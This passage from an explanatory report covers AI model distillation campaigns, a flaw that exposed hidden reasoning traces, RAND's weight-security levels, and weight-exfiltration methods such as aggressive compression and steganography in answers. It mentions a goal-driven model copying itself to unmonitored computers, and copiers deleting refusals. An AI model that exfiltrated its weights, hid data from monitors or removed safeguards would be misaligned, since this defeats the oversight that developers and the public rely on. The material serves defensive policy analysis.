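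On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies believe that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

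The advisory makes the claims more credible because the agencies behind it can draw on secret intelligence. Its entries for each company list the American models and the skills copied from them, but don't include the account records a reader would need to check the claims.

Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The original R1 can't have learned from it, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also state that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus as a target. The agencies may know something that Anthropic didn't publish. These problems cast little doubt on the general finding that the companies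 were copying, which several sources support, but they are a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about particular models.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, shows the approaches the model tried and abandoned and the mistakes it corrected. A model trained only on final answers has to learn on its own how to reach them. The 2026 paper *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes copying from answers alone as workable but copying from reasoning as substantially more effective. This explains why developers hide the traces. OpenAI gives customers who build software on its models an optional summary instead of the full trace.

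In October 2026 the security firm Xint published a way around this. OpenAI's service can compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer can't read. Xint found that such an item could carry one OpenAI model's hidden reasoning to another OpenAI model, which would then reveal it. According to Xint, OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*).

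OpenAI had blocked a similar attack in August, after other researchers showed that a company's weaker models could expose the encrypted reasoning of its stronger ones. The attack had also worked on Anthropic's and Google's models. OpenAI's fix didn't cover the compression feature. A developer that hides reasoning but lets customers carry it from one request to the next has to protect every feature that handles it, including any it adds later.

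Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the flaw could have made distillation cheaper. Xint didn't report training a model on the traces it recovered, so the size of the saving is unknown. AI developers have reported attempts to collect such traces. Infosecurity Magazine notes that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had broken up an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and Anthropic accuses Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu of collecting Claude's reasoning.

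### What answers leave out

Distillation works best for skills that show in the text, such as writing code, using tools or setting out a proof. The copier doesn't get the stronger model's weights, so it can't duplicate the model exactly, and it doesn't get the training methods, the record of failed experiments or the chips. Abilities that the copier's prompts don't bring out may not transfer at all, and a smaller model may not be able to hold all of a larger one's abilities. Errors also transfer unless the copier can spot them.

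Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for both. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because so much of the training of current models goes into reasoning that applies across subjects.

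Most of the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. The developer's filters aren't part of the collected answers, and the copier can delete any refusals from those answers before training.

### How much copying explains

The agencies' phrase "critical core" is the strongest published claim about how much the Chinese companies relied on distillation. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on it, and Just Security concludes that China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Both claims are considerably weaker than the agencies', because a company could get a significant part of its progress from copying and still have to do most of the work itself.

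The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how much its model improved. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the collected answers and one without, and compare them. None of the accusers has published such a test for Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so the campaigns could have helped a great deal.

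Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a company wouldn't go to that trouble, or risk the embarrassment, for data it considered worthless. But the data was very cheap at the prices assumed above, so even a modest improvement might have been enough to justify the campaign.

There is also evidence that MiniMax and Z.ai did a lot of independent work. Denain and Wu estimate that both companies spent most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Some of that work may have served distillation, since cleaning and testing copied answers also uses computing, but a company that simply trained on Claude's answers would have had much less need to experiment.

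DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million would be misleading even without any copying, because it covers only the official training of V3. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the copied data.

A rival also needs chips to train on the answers it has collected and to serve the finished model to customers. Lawfare describes export controls as complementary to measures against distillation, since Chinese firms can't yet match Nvidia's chips in quality or quantity. Copying therefore can't fully explain a rival's success, because two companies with the same collection of answers would get different results if one had more chips or better engineers.

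Better defences against copying would give a rough test of how much it helps Chinese companies keep up. Open-weight models, most of the best of them Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months. If American developers stopped most of the copying and the gap grew to a year, that would suggest copying had done much to keep it small. A gap that stayed at four months would suggest that the Chinese companies' own research explained more of their progress. Changes in the supply of chips could also affect the gap, so a single year's figures wouldn't be enough.

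### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Fortune (2026) asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. Chinese companies aren't the only ones to have trained models on a competitor's outputs. Engadget notes that Elon Musk, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that xAI had done so with OpenAI's. The advisory also lists xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied.

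The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and its regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who accept it. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought some of its Claude transcripts from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. It would also be difficult to win a judgment against a company in China and collect the money.

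"Theft" fits less well, because the developer keeps its model and sold the copied answers willingly. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so it offers little protection for text that a model wrote by itself. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps confidential. A developer can hardly claim this for answers it sends to millions of customers, but it has a better argument for reasoning traces, which it encrypts and withholds. Using stolen cards or other people's credentials is a crime whatever the purpose.

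Developers' complaints about distillation also face a moral objection. They trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and some of those writers feel about Claude much as Anthropic feels about Kimi. One difference is that a rival uses a model's answers to build a direct substitute for that model, though authors and newspapers say chatbots are substitutes for their work too. The national security case against the campaigns doesn't depend on who is right, because a government can reasonably worry about the spread of hacking skills without deciding who owns a model's answers.

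### Defences and their cost to honest users

Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together. It uses classifiers to look for signs of distillation, asks some users to prove their identity, and shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud providers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

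Attempts to stop the copying have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. But Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing the model also repeatedly prevented it from demonstrating those skills.

Another defence, which the agencies recommend, is to make the responses to suspected copiers subtly worse. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options including less thorough reasoning, deliberate inconsistencies of style, and moving the suspect to a less capable model without notice. The changes are kept secret because a copier that knew it had been caught would open new accounts. If it doesn't notice, it may train its next model on poor data.

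An honest customer caught by mistake wouldn't know either. The agencies treat continuous use as a warning sign, but a business that has built Claude into its own software may have good reasons to use it day and night. If a developer with a million accounts wrongly suspected one in a thousand, a thousand customers would be paying full price for weaker answers. They could have complained if they had been blocked, but instead they might rely on slightly worse legal or medical information.

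Safety researchers are especially likely to be mistaken for distillers. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of distillation as a very high volume of requests, repetitive prompts, and a focus on a few valuable skills. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack looks much the same. If the developer secretly weakened the model's answers to an outside tester, the tester would conclude that the model was less dangerous than it is. A developer can exempt testers it knows about, but then independent testing requires the developer's permission.

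Identity checks and hidden reasoning affect many more people, but less severely. Users who must send identity documents lose some privacy, and programmers who see only a summary of the model's reasoning have less information to work out why it made a mistake. Anthropic has also stopped new accounts on its programming service from changing earlier parts of a conversation that contains hidden reasoning, although some legitimate software may need to make such changes. In February the company said it wanted countermeasures that wouldn't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but it didn't say how many of those customers its existing countermeasures had affected.

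One developer's defences can also push copying onto another developer's models. After failing with Fable, Zhipu's staff turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. According to Anthropic, they did so because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic could retire Opus 4.6 or strengthen its safeguards, but it has no control over its competitor's model.

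## RAND's five security levels, and what developers and laws require

How easily someone can steal a model file depends on the security of the developer's computers, buildings and staff. Blocking suspicious customers does not protect the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for this security. Its top level, SL5, was not achievable when the study appeared. A year later, one expert estimated that most developers were two or three levels below SL5.

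### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 routes by which an attacker could steal weights or get closer to them, in nine groups.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a hidden backdoor in the login software |
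| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from electronic equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an agent hired |

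Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations. Some cost little, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a device.

A developer can't make up for a gap in one group by spending more on another. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. But if there is also a 1% chance that someone has left a spare copy of the weights on an unprotected server, going from four layers to eight lowers the total risk only from 1.8% to 1%. More layers can't lower it below 1%, so the developer would do better to look for spare copies than to add them.

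### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities, and defines each security level by the class it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multi-factor login, limits on who can open sensitive files, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keeping weights on servers and off laptops, guarding data centres, outside security reviews |
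| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, decoys that expose intruders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, encryption that protects weights while chips are using them, critical rules built into hardware |
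| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A network with no outside connections, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred ordinary operations a year, but only a handful at full effort. A developer can therefore come to need SL5 because a state that was already mildly interested in its model now wants it badly.

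RAND is also less confident about the top level. It defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" stop the attackers that level covers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

### How RAND made its estimates

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security specialists from industry and senior staff of AI companies. The experts scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack route in a single operation. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if it didn't reach them.

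The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that the defence blocks. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. A security team used to criminals may never have had to consider these routes.

The scores are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes and the researchers looked for the centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about how well the most capable attackers could be stopped. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most.

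RAND thinks its scores for states may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the attacks they know about by the strongest states never become public. Prices can also mislead, because a web browser flaw might cost $500,000 to buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

The scores also date from 2024, before AI models were much help in finding software flaws. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Claude Mythos Preview went much further in 2026. RAND treated access to large numbers of unknown flaws as a reason for the extra layers at SL4. If a criminal group can now use a model to find that many such flaws, defences that would have stopped the group in 2024 may no longer be enough.

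### Who would want stolen weights

The motive for stealing weights depends on the thief and the model. Dave Banerjee reviews the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he describes as hastily written, and finds several weak.

Banerjee thinks a thief is unlikely to make money by selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, has fewer chips than OpenAI and couldn't match its prices. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. Another government might pay more than $100 million for them, but he doubts they are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

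A model could also be stolen or leaked for reasons other than sales. A thief could remove its safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development. Activists could publish it on principle, though Banerjee considers this very unlikely. A model with its own goals might copy itself to unmonitored computers. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to overtake the leader.

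Suppose a thief has the model for four months before equally good open-weight models appear, and the model multiplies the speed of research by *m*. In that time the thief does work that would otherwise take 4*m* months, an advantage of 4(*m* − 1) months. Banerjee's example is a model that makes research five times faster, which would put the thief 16 months ahead. With *m* = 1.2, the advantage is less than a month.

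A thief would probably get a lower *m* than the owner. Suppose half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, and the model makes only the other half five times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 of the original time, so *m* is about 1.7 and the gain is 2.7 months. A country short of chips would wait longer for its experiments and have to use some of its chips to run the stolen model.

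METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping. This suggests that *m* was still far below 5, in which case stealing an unreleased model would gain the thief a few months at most. That could still be worth a lot to a competitor, since the leading American companies are only months apart.

Distillation strengthens Banerjee's argument, because a rival can cheaply copy many of a released model's abilities by training on its answers, but would have to steal an unreleased model.

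The argument is weaker when a developer blocks the most dangerous abilities of a model it sells. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6 Astra, for example, could remove its block on advanced hacking requests and get help that ordinary customers can't buy. Open-weight models may also be further behind in hacking than they are on average. A thief who wants these abilities can therefore find a released model almost as attractive as an unreleased one.

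### What developers promise

By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that eleven of these policies cover protecting model weights. The policies differ greatly in how much they commit each company to do.

| Developer | Policy on weights, as of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommends SL2 for models that help with weapons, hacking or manipulation, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it |
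| OpenAI | Requires layered defences, managed access and audits for "High" models, with extra controls during development for "Critical" ones |
| Meta | Limits access to its most dangerous models to a few experts, with protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Uses four levels of its own, the highest of which should withstand thieves with state support |

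Google's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. It recommends SL2 for models with dangerous hacking abilities, but RAND warns that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom it considers one of the biggest risks at that level. A company that did only what Google recommends for such a model would therefore have little protection against an employee like Linwei Ding, though Google may well do more in practice. Google also says the whole industry must adopt SL4 for models that automate AI research, which suggests that it doesn't want to bear the cost alone.

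OpenAI's policy lists types of control instead of a level on RAND's scale. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the policy before any of its models became Critical. GPT-6 Astra became Critical in September 2026.

Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's older policy set required security measures for each level of capability. The February 2026 version introduced a roadmap of safety and security goals. Anthropic describes these as public goals against which it will grade its own progress, "not hard commitments." Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) leaves out some details that could help attackers, though all full-time employees and the board can read the complete version. Leaving them out is sensible, but it means outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's own grades. Anthropic (2026) says that since April, the trust that elects most of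 its board has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

The policy also has no threshold for hacking ability, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offensive hacking isn't among the policy's four main threats, although it prompted more of the risk report's changes than anything else, including changes to the part on weight security.

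Thiergart's talk gives an outside estimate of how well developers were protecting their weights. She works with the companies on security, and she thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 forbids. Her estimate is an informed guess from a year and a half ago, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved many engineers to security.

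### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's older promise was specific enough for critics to accuse the company of breaking it. Under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard, Anthropic promised to protect weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the standard took effect, it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that promise. The term is misleading because it covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill.

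In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. Claude's weights are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. A corporate espionage team at one of those companies could get to the machines with an executive's support and, if competent, read the weights from the machines' memory.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protection everywhere it deployed Claude, including in the cloud. Another Anthropic employee said that the May change had excluded this kind of attack from the promise anyway. Under that reading, some of the cloud companies' staff would count as insiders. Habryka estimated that this definition of insiders covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

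The employee then said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had it. This makes the excluded group much smaller. But it weakens the reply to Habryka, because an executive without authorised access would no longer be an insider, so the promise would cover an attack by that executive's team.

Another commenter doubted that the attack would work, because Amazon designed its Nitro system to give its own staff no access to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that claim. Habryka's side answered that this doesn't settle what a team with unlimited access to the hardware could do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that answer, noting that the makers of AI chips leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against.

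Habryka's argument about the wording of the promise is stronger than his argument about the danger. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. The theft would also damage their own investment, because all three earn money by hosting Claude and own shares in Anthropic. Still, Anthropic and readers of its promise interpret it so differently that the public can't learn much from it about how well the company protects its weights.

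### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and Tzfati belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its draft standard, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft describes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To stop them, a developer would do its training, research and internal work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in even more isolated areas, each inside a single building, where machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. People would enter the most sensitive rooms in pairs, after close vetting.

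Thiergart and colleagues say the draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Several problems remain unsolved. Private companies may not be able to vet employees well enough without government help, and nobody knows how to reliably find malicious material hidden in training data. Training one model across several distant sites may also become impractical.

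Selling the model would be even harder. RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. In her talk, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a developer could keep running a model at all under SL5. The draft covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, but customers need some connection to the machines that run it. For now, a developer that wants the strongest protection would probably have to give up selling the model, so a company that needs the revenue will tend to settle for a lower level.

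### Whether strong protection is worth its price

Thiergart called SL5 "really, really hard" and thought the industry had started about three years late, but she still believed it could succeed. She said the usual government methods don't suit AI companies because many of their engineers aren't American citizens, security clearances take too long, and dividing staff into small closed groups would reduce productivity too much. She added that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

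In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage disagrees with people who think nobody can protect AI from states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts many of their points, including that a company can't reasonably halve the speed of its research when its competitors are only a few months behind. At half speed, a developer with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if its rivals kept up their pace. If security measures slowed it by only 10%, the lead would last 30 months.

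Brundage therefore proposes to concentrate on protecting the weights. A large model's weights take up terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out than a training method, and hardly anyone needs to handle the file itself, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A developer could keep the weights on an isolated system with a few closely watched connections and a limit on how fast data can leave, while the rest of its work stayed more open. He proposes this only for the models that need it.

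He compares weights to the secret keys behind secure websites. Some would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely protect them while much of the world relies on them. Strong protection and heavy use can therefore go together. But a key is tiny, and a small tamper-resistant device can do all the calculations that need it, whereas a frontier model runs on far more hardware. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI, but did not find any ready to use.

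Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building it again. That would deter a rival with plenty of chips, but not necessarily a country that export controls have cut off from them. A state can also spread the cost of its hacking tools over many targets.

### Why a developer may spend too little

A developer pays the full cost of protecting its weights but suffers only part of the harm if someone steals them. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 10%. If a theft would cost the developer $400 million, the measure prevents an average of $40 million a year in losses to the developer, so the company is better off without it. If the theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the measure prevents an average of $240 million a year in total losses and is worth its cost.

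Banerjee's reasoning suggests that the developer may lose little when its model is stolen. A thief who can't compete for customers takes few sales from the developer, and a state that uses the model in secret takes almost none. If the state uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never know where the attack came from. Brundage adds that the public may never hear of a theft, in which case the developer's reputation doesn't suffer either.

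The gap is narrower for a model that speeds up research, because a thief who used it to overtake the developer would harm the developer directly. Companies therefore have more reason to protect their internal models than models that mainly endanger outsiders.

Government support could reduce the problem. Brundage wants public funding for encryption that works while a model is running, and for secure software that any developer could use. Companies underinvest in such research because their rivals benefit from it too. Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

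A commenter on Habryka's post argues the opposite, that poor security could be good for the world. A company may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a training run if its competitors can steal the result, and foreign governments could use stolen weights to check whether a model threatens them. The first point holds only if the company expects to lose a lot from a theft, and the example above shows why it may not. And a government that steals a model to inspect it can also use it.

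### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the article doesn't define "adequate".

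A voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 is more specific. Companies that sign it set a goal of protecting against at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly RAND's SL3. They keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and have outsiders test their defences. The security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, which fits Banerjee's view that the weaker model is hardly worth stealing.

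The European Commission's AI Office supervises these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with Article 55. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally.

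California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. As METR quotes it, the definition covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so a model can count as dangerous even when it is only being stored.

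SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer could comply by accurately describing weak protection and providing what it described. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier model. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the state's best way of finding out whether a company provides the security it described. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators, who would add an outside check.

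Neither law requires an inspector to approve a company's security before it trains or releases a model. Developers choose for themselves whether to aim for SL4 or SL5.

The rules on reporting a theft also differ. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Companies that sign the European Code promise to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. If developers everywhere had to report every theft they discovered, the lack of publicly known thefts would be better evidence that few had happened.

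## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

A thief who has broken into a developer's servers still has to get the weights out. The file is enormous, while a chatbot's answers are mostly short text. A developer can therefore cap the rate of outgoing data at a level that serves customers but makes theft slow, as Brundage proposes. How long this egress limit delays a thief depends on how far the thief can compress the weights and how much data customers need.

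### How long a theft takes

The time needed to remove a model is

*time = size in bytes / (compression factor × outgoing rate)*

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 1 megabyte a second needs about 23 days to copy it all. Compressing the weights sixteenfold first cuts this to about a day and a half.

The outgoing rate in the formula is the traffic the thief can use unnoticed, which may be far less than the connection can carry. The starting size varies because many developers already run their models at one byte or half a byte per weight. The compression factors below are all relative to two bytes per weight, so sixteenfold compression means one bit per weight.

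*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, two terabytes of stolen weights would equal a day's text for 67 million users. If a model has only a few thousand users, the theft would stand out clearly from normal traffic. A service with 100 million users sends out more than two terabytes of text every day, so its total traffic is a much weaker sign of theft.

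### Capping the flow

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a data centre, so it limits what a thief can steal over the network, whichever software flaw or stolen password let them in. The limit has to hold even when the attacker controls the servers behind it, so it should not depend on those servers' software. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the areas that hold weights. Anyone with a legitimate reason to move more data would have to carry it out on encrypted disks.

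*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic already uses egress limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explores ways to tighten the limits without cutting off customers. Both papers have authors at Anthropic.

The second paper relies on text usually compressing better than weights. A language model can largely predict the next word, so a sender only has to transmit what the prediction missed. With a small model adapted to the topic, chatbot replies shrank to about 9% of their size as tokens, with no text lost. Asking the stronger model for a shorter version first reduced some mathematics answers to about 4%, though the customer then gets a different text.

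The most extreme version sends only ten bits. Anthropic's small model Haiku drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The larger model Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. On easier tests, Haiku corrected 23% to 72% of the problems it had got wrong but a larger model had got right. On harder tests, it corrected 7% to 38%.

These results overstate how much Opus helped. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests, and on competition mathematics it did better (11% compared with 7%). Much of the improvement therefore came from giving Haiku a second look at its work. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered, which it wouldn't have in normal use. A developer could protect Opus this way, but few customers would pay Opus prices for answers that came mostly from Haiku.

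### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers compress models to make them run faster, so the compressed version has to work immediately, but a thief can accept one that needs repair. Brown and colleagues compressed two small open-weight models much further than usual, then restored them with a little extra training. They measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

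| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% (original) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% (original) |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5% |

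The paper describes the result at 1.15 bits as sixteenfold compression without reduced performance, but 16/1.15 is closer to 14. The compression also did some damage that the test score doesn't reflect. The smaller model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from about 27 to 40, which means it became noticeably worse at predicting what comes next.

Compression damaged the larger model much more. At 1.52 bits per weight it scored below the original small model, so a thief would have got a better model by stealing the small one. Brown and colleagues gave the larger model only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the small model, which may explain the difference. They suggest that a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, might withstand 160-fold compression. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not run full tests of the model's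 abilities.

They also estimated how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion weights, a size chosen to resemble GPT-4. They assumed that a thief could receive data through at most 200,000 of the service's 100 million daily users and hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts received. The table uses these upper limits, with and without their assumed 32-fold compression.

| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed weights | 32-fold compression |
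|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's headline claim, that compression cuts a theft from months to days, applies to a service that sends text and images. If the service sends only text, the theft still takes half a year. The assumptions also favour the thief. The 32-fold compression is beyond anything in the quality tests, and 200,000 accounts is far more than the 24,000 or so used in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. With 24,000 accounts, every time in the table would be about eight times as long.

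A shorter theft also gives the developer less time to notice. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, a thief has a 0.2% chance of completing the 16-year theft, but an 83% chance of completing the 188-day one. This calculation uses a constant daily chance of detection, though in reality it would probably rise with the amount of data the thief sends.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences:

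- Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. In the example of a day and a half, that adds at most about three and a half hours.
- Regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces copied at different times. The researchers found a cheap way around this for a single layer of the model, though rebuilding the whole model at once was much harder.
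- A watermark in the weights can record when and where a copy was in use. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it after further training.

They favour the watermark because it is effective and takes few resources. But it only helps if the developer can examine the stolen weights, which a state using them in secret would never allow. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. It did survive further training, but only about a thousandth as much as they used to repair the small compressed model.

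### Checking answers for hidden data

Thieves can avoid increasing the traffic by hiding data in answers that are leaving anyway, which is called steganography. For example, a compromised server could send one bit of the weights to an accomplice posing as a customer each time it chooses between "big" and "large".

In a 2025 study, Rinberg and colleagues propose a system to limit how much a thief can hide this way. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but its random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should give the same answer. The developer records every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server recalculates a random sample of the answers.

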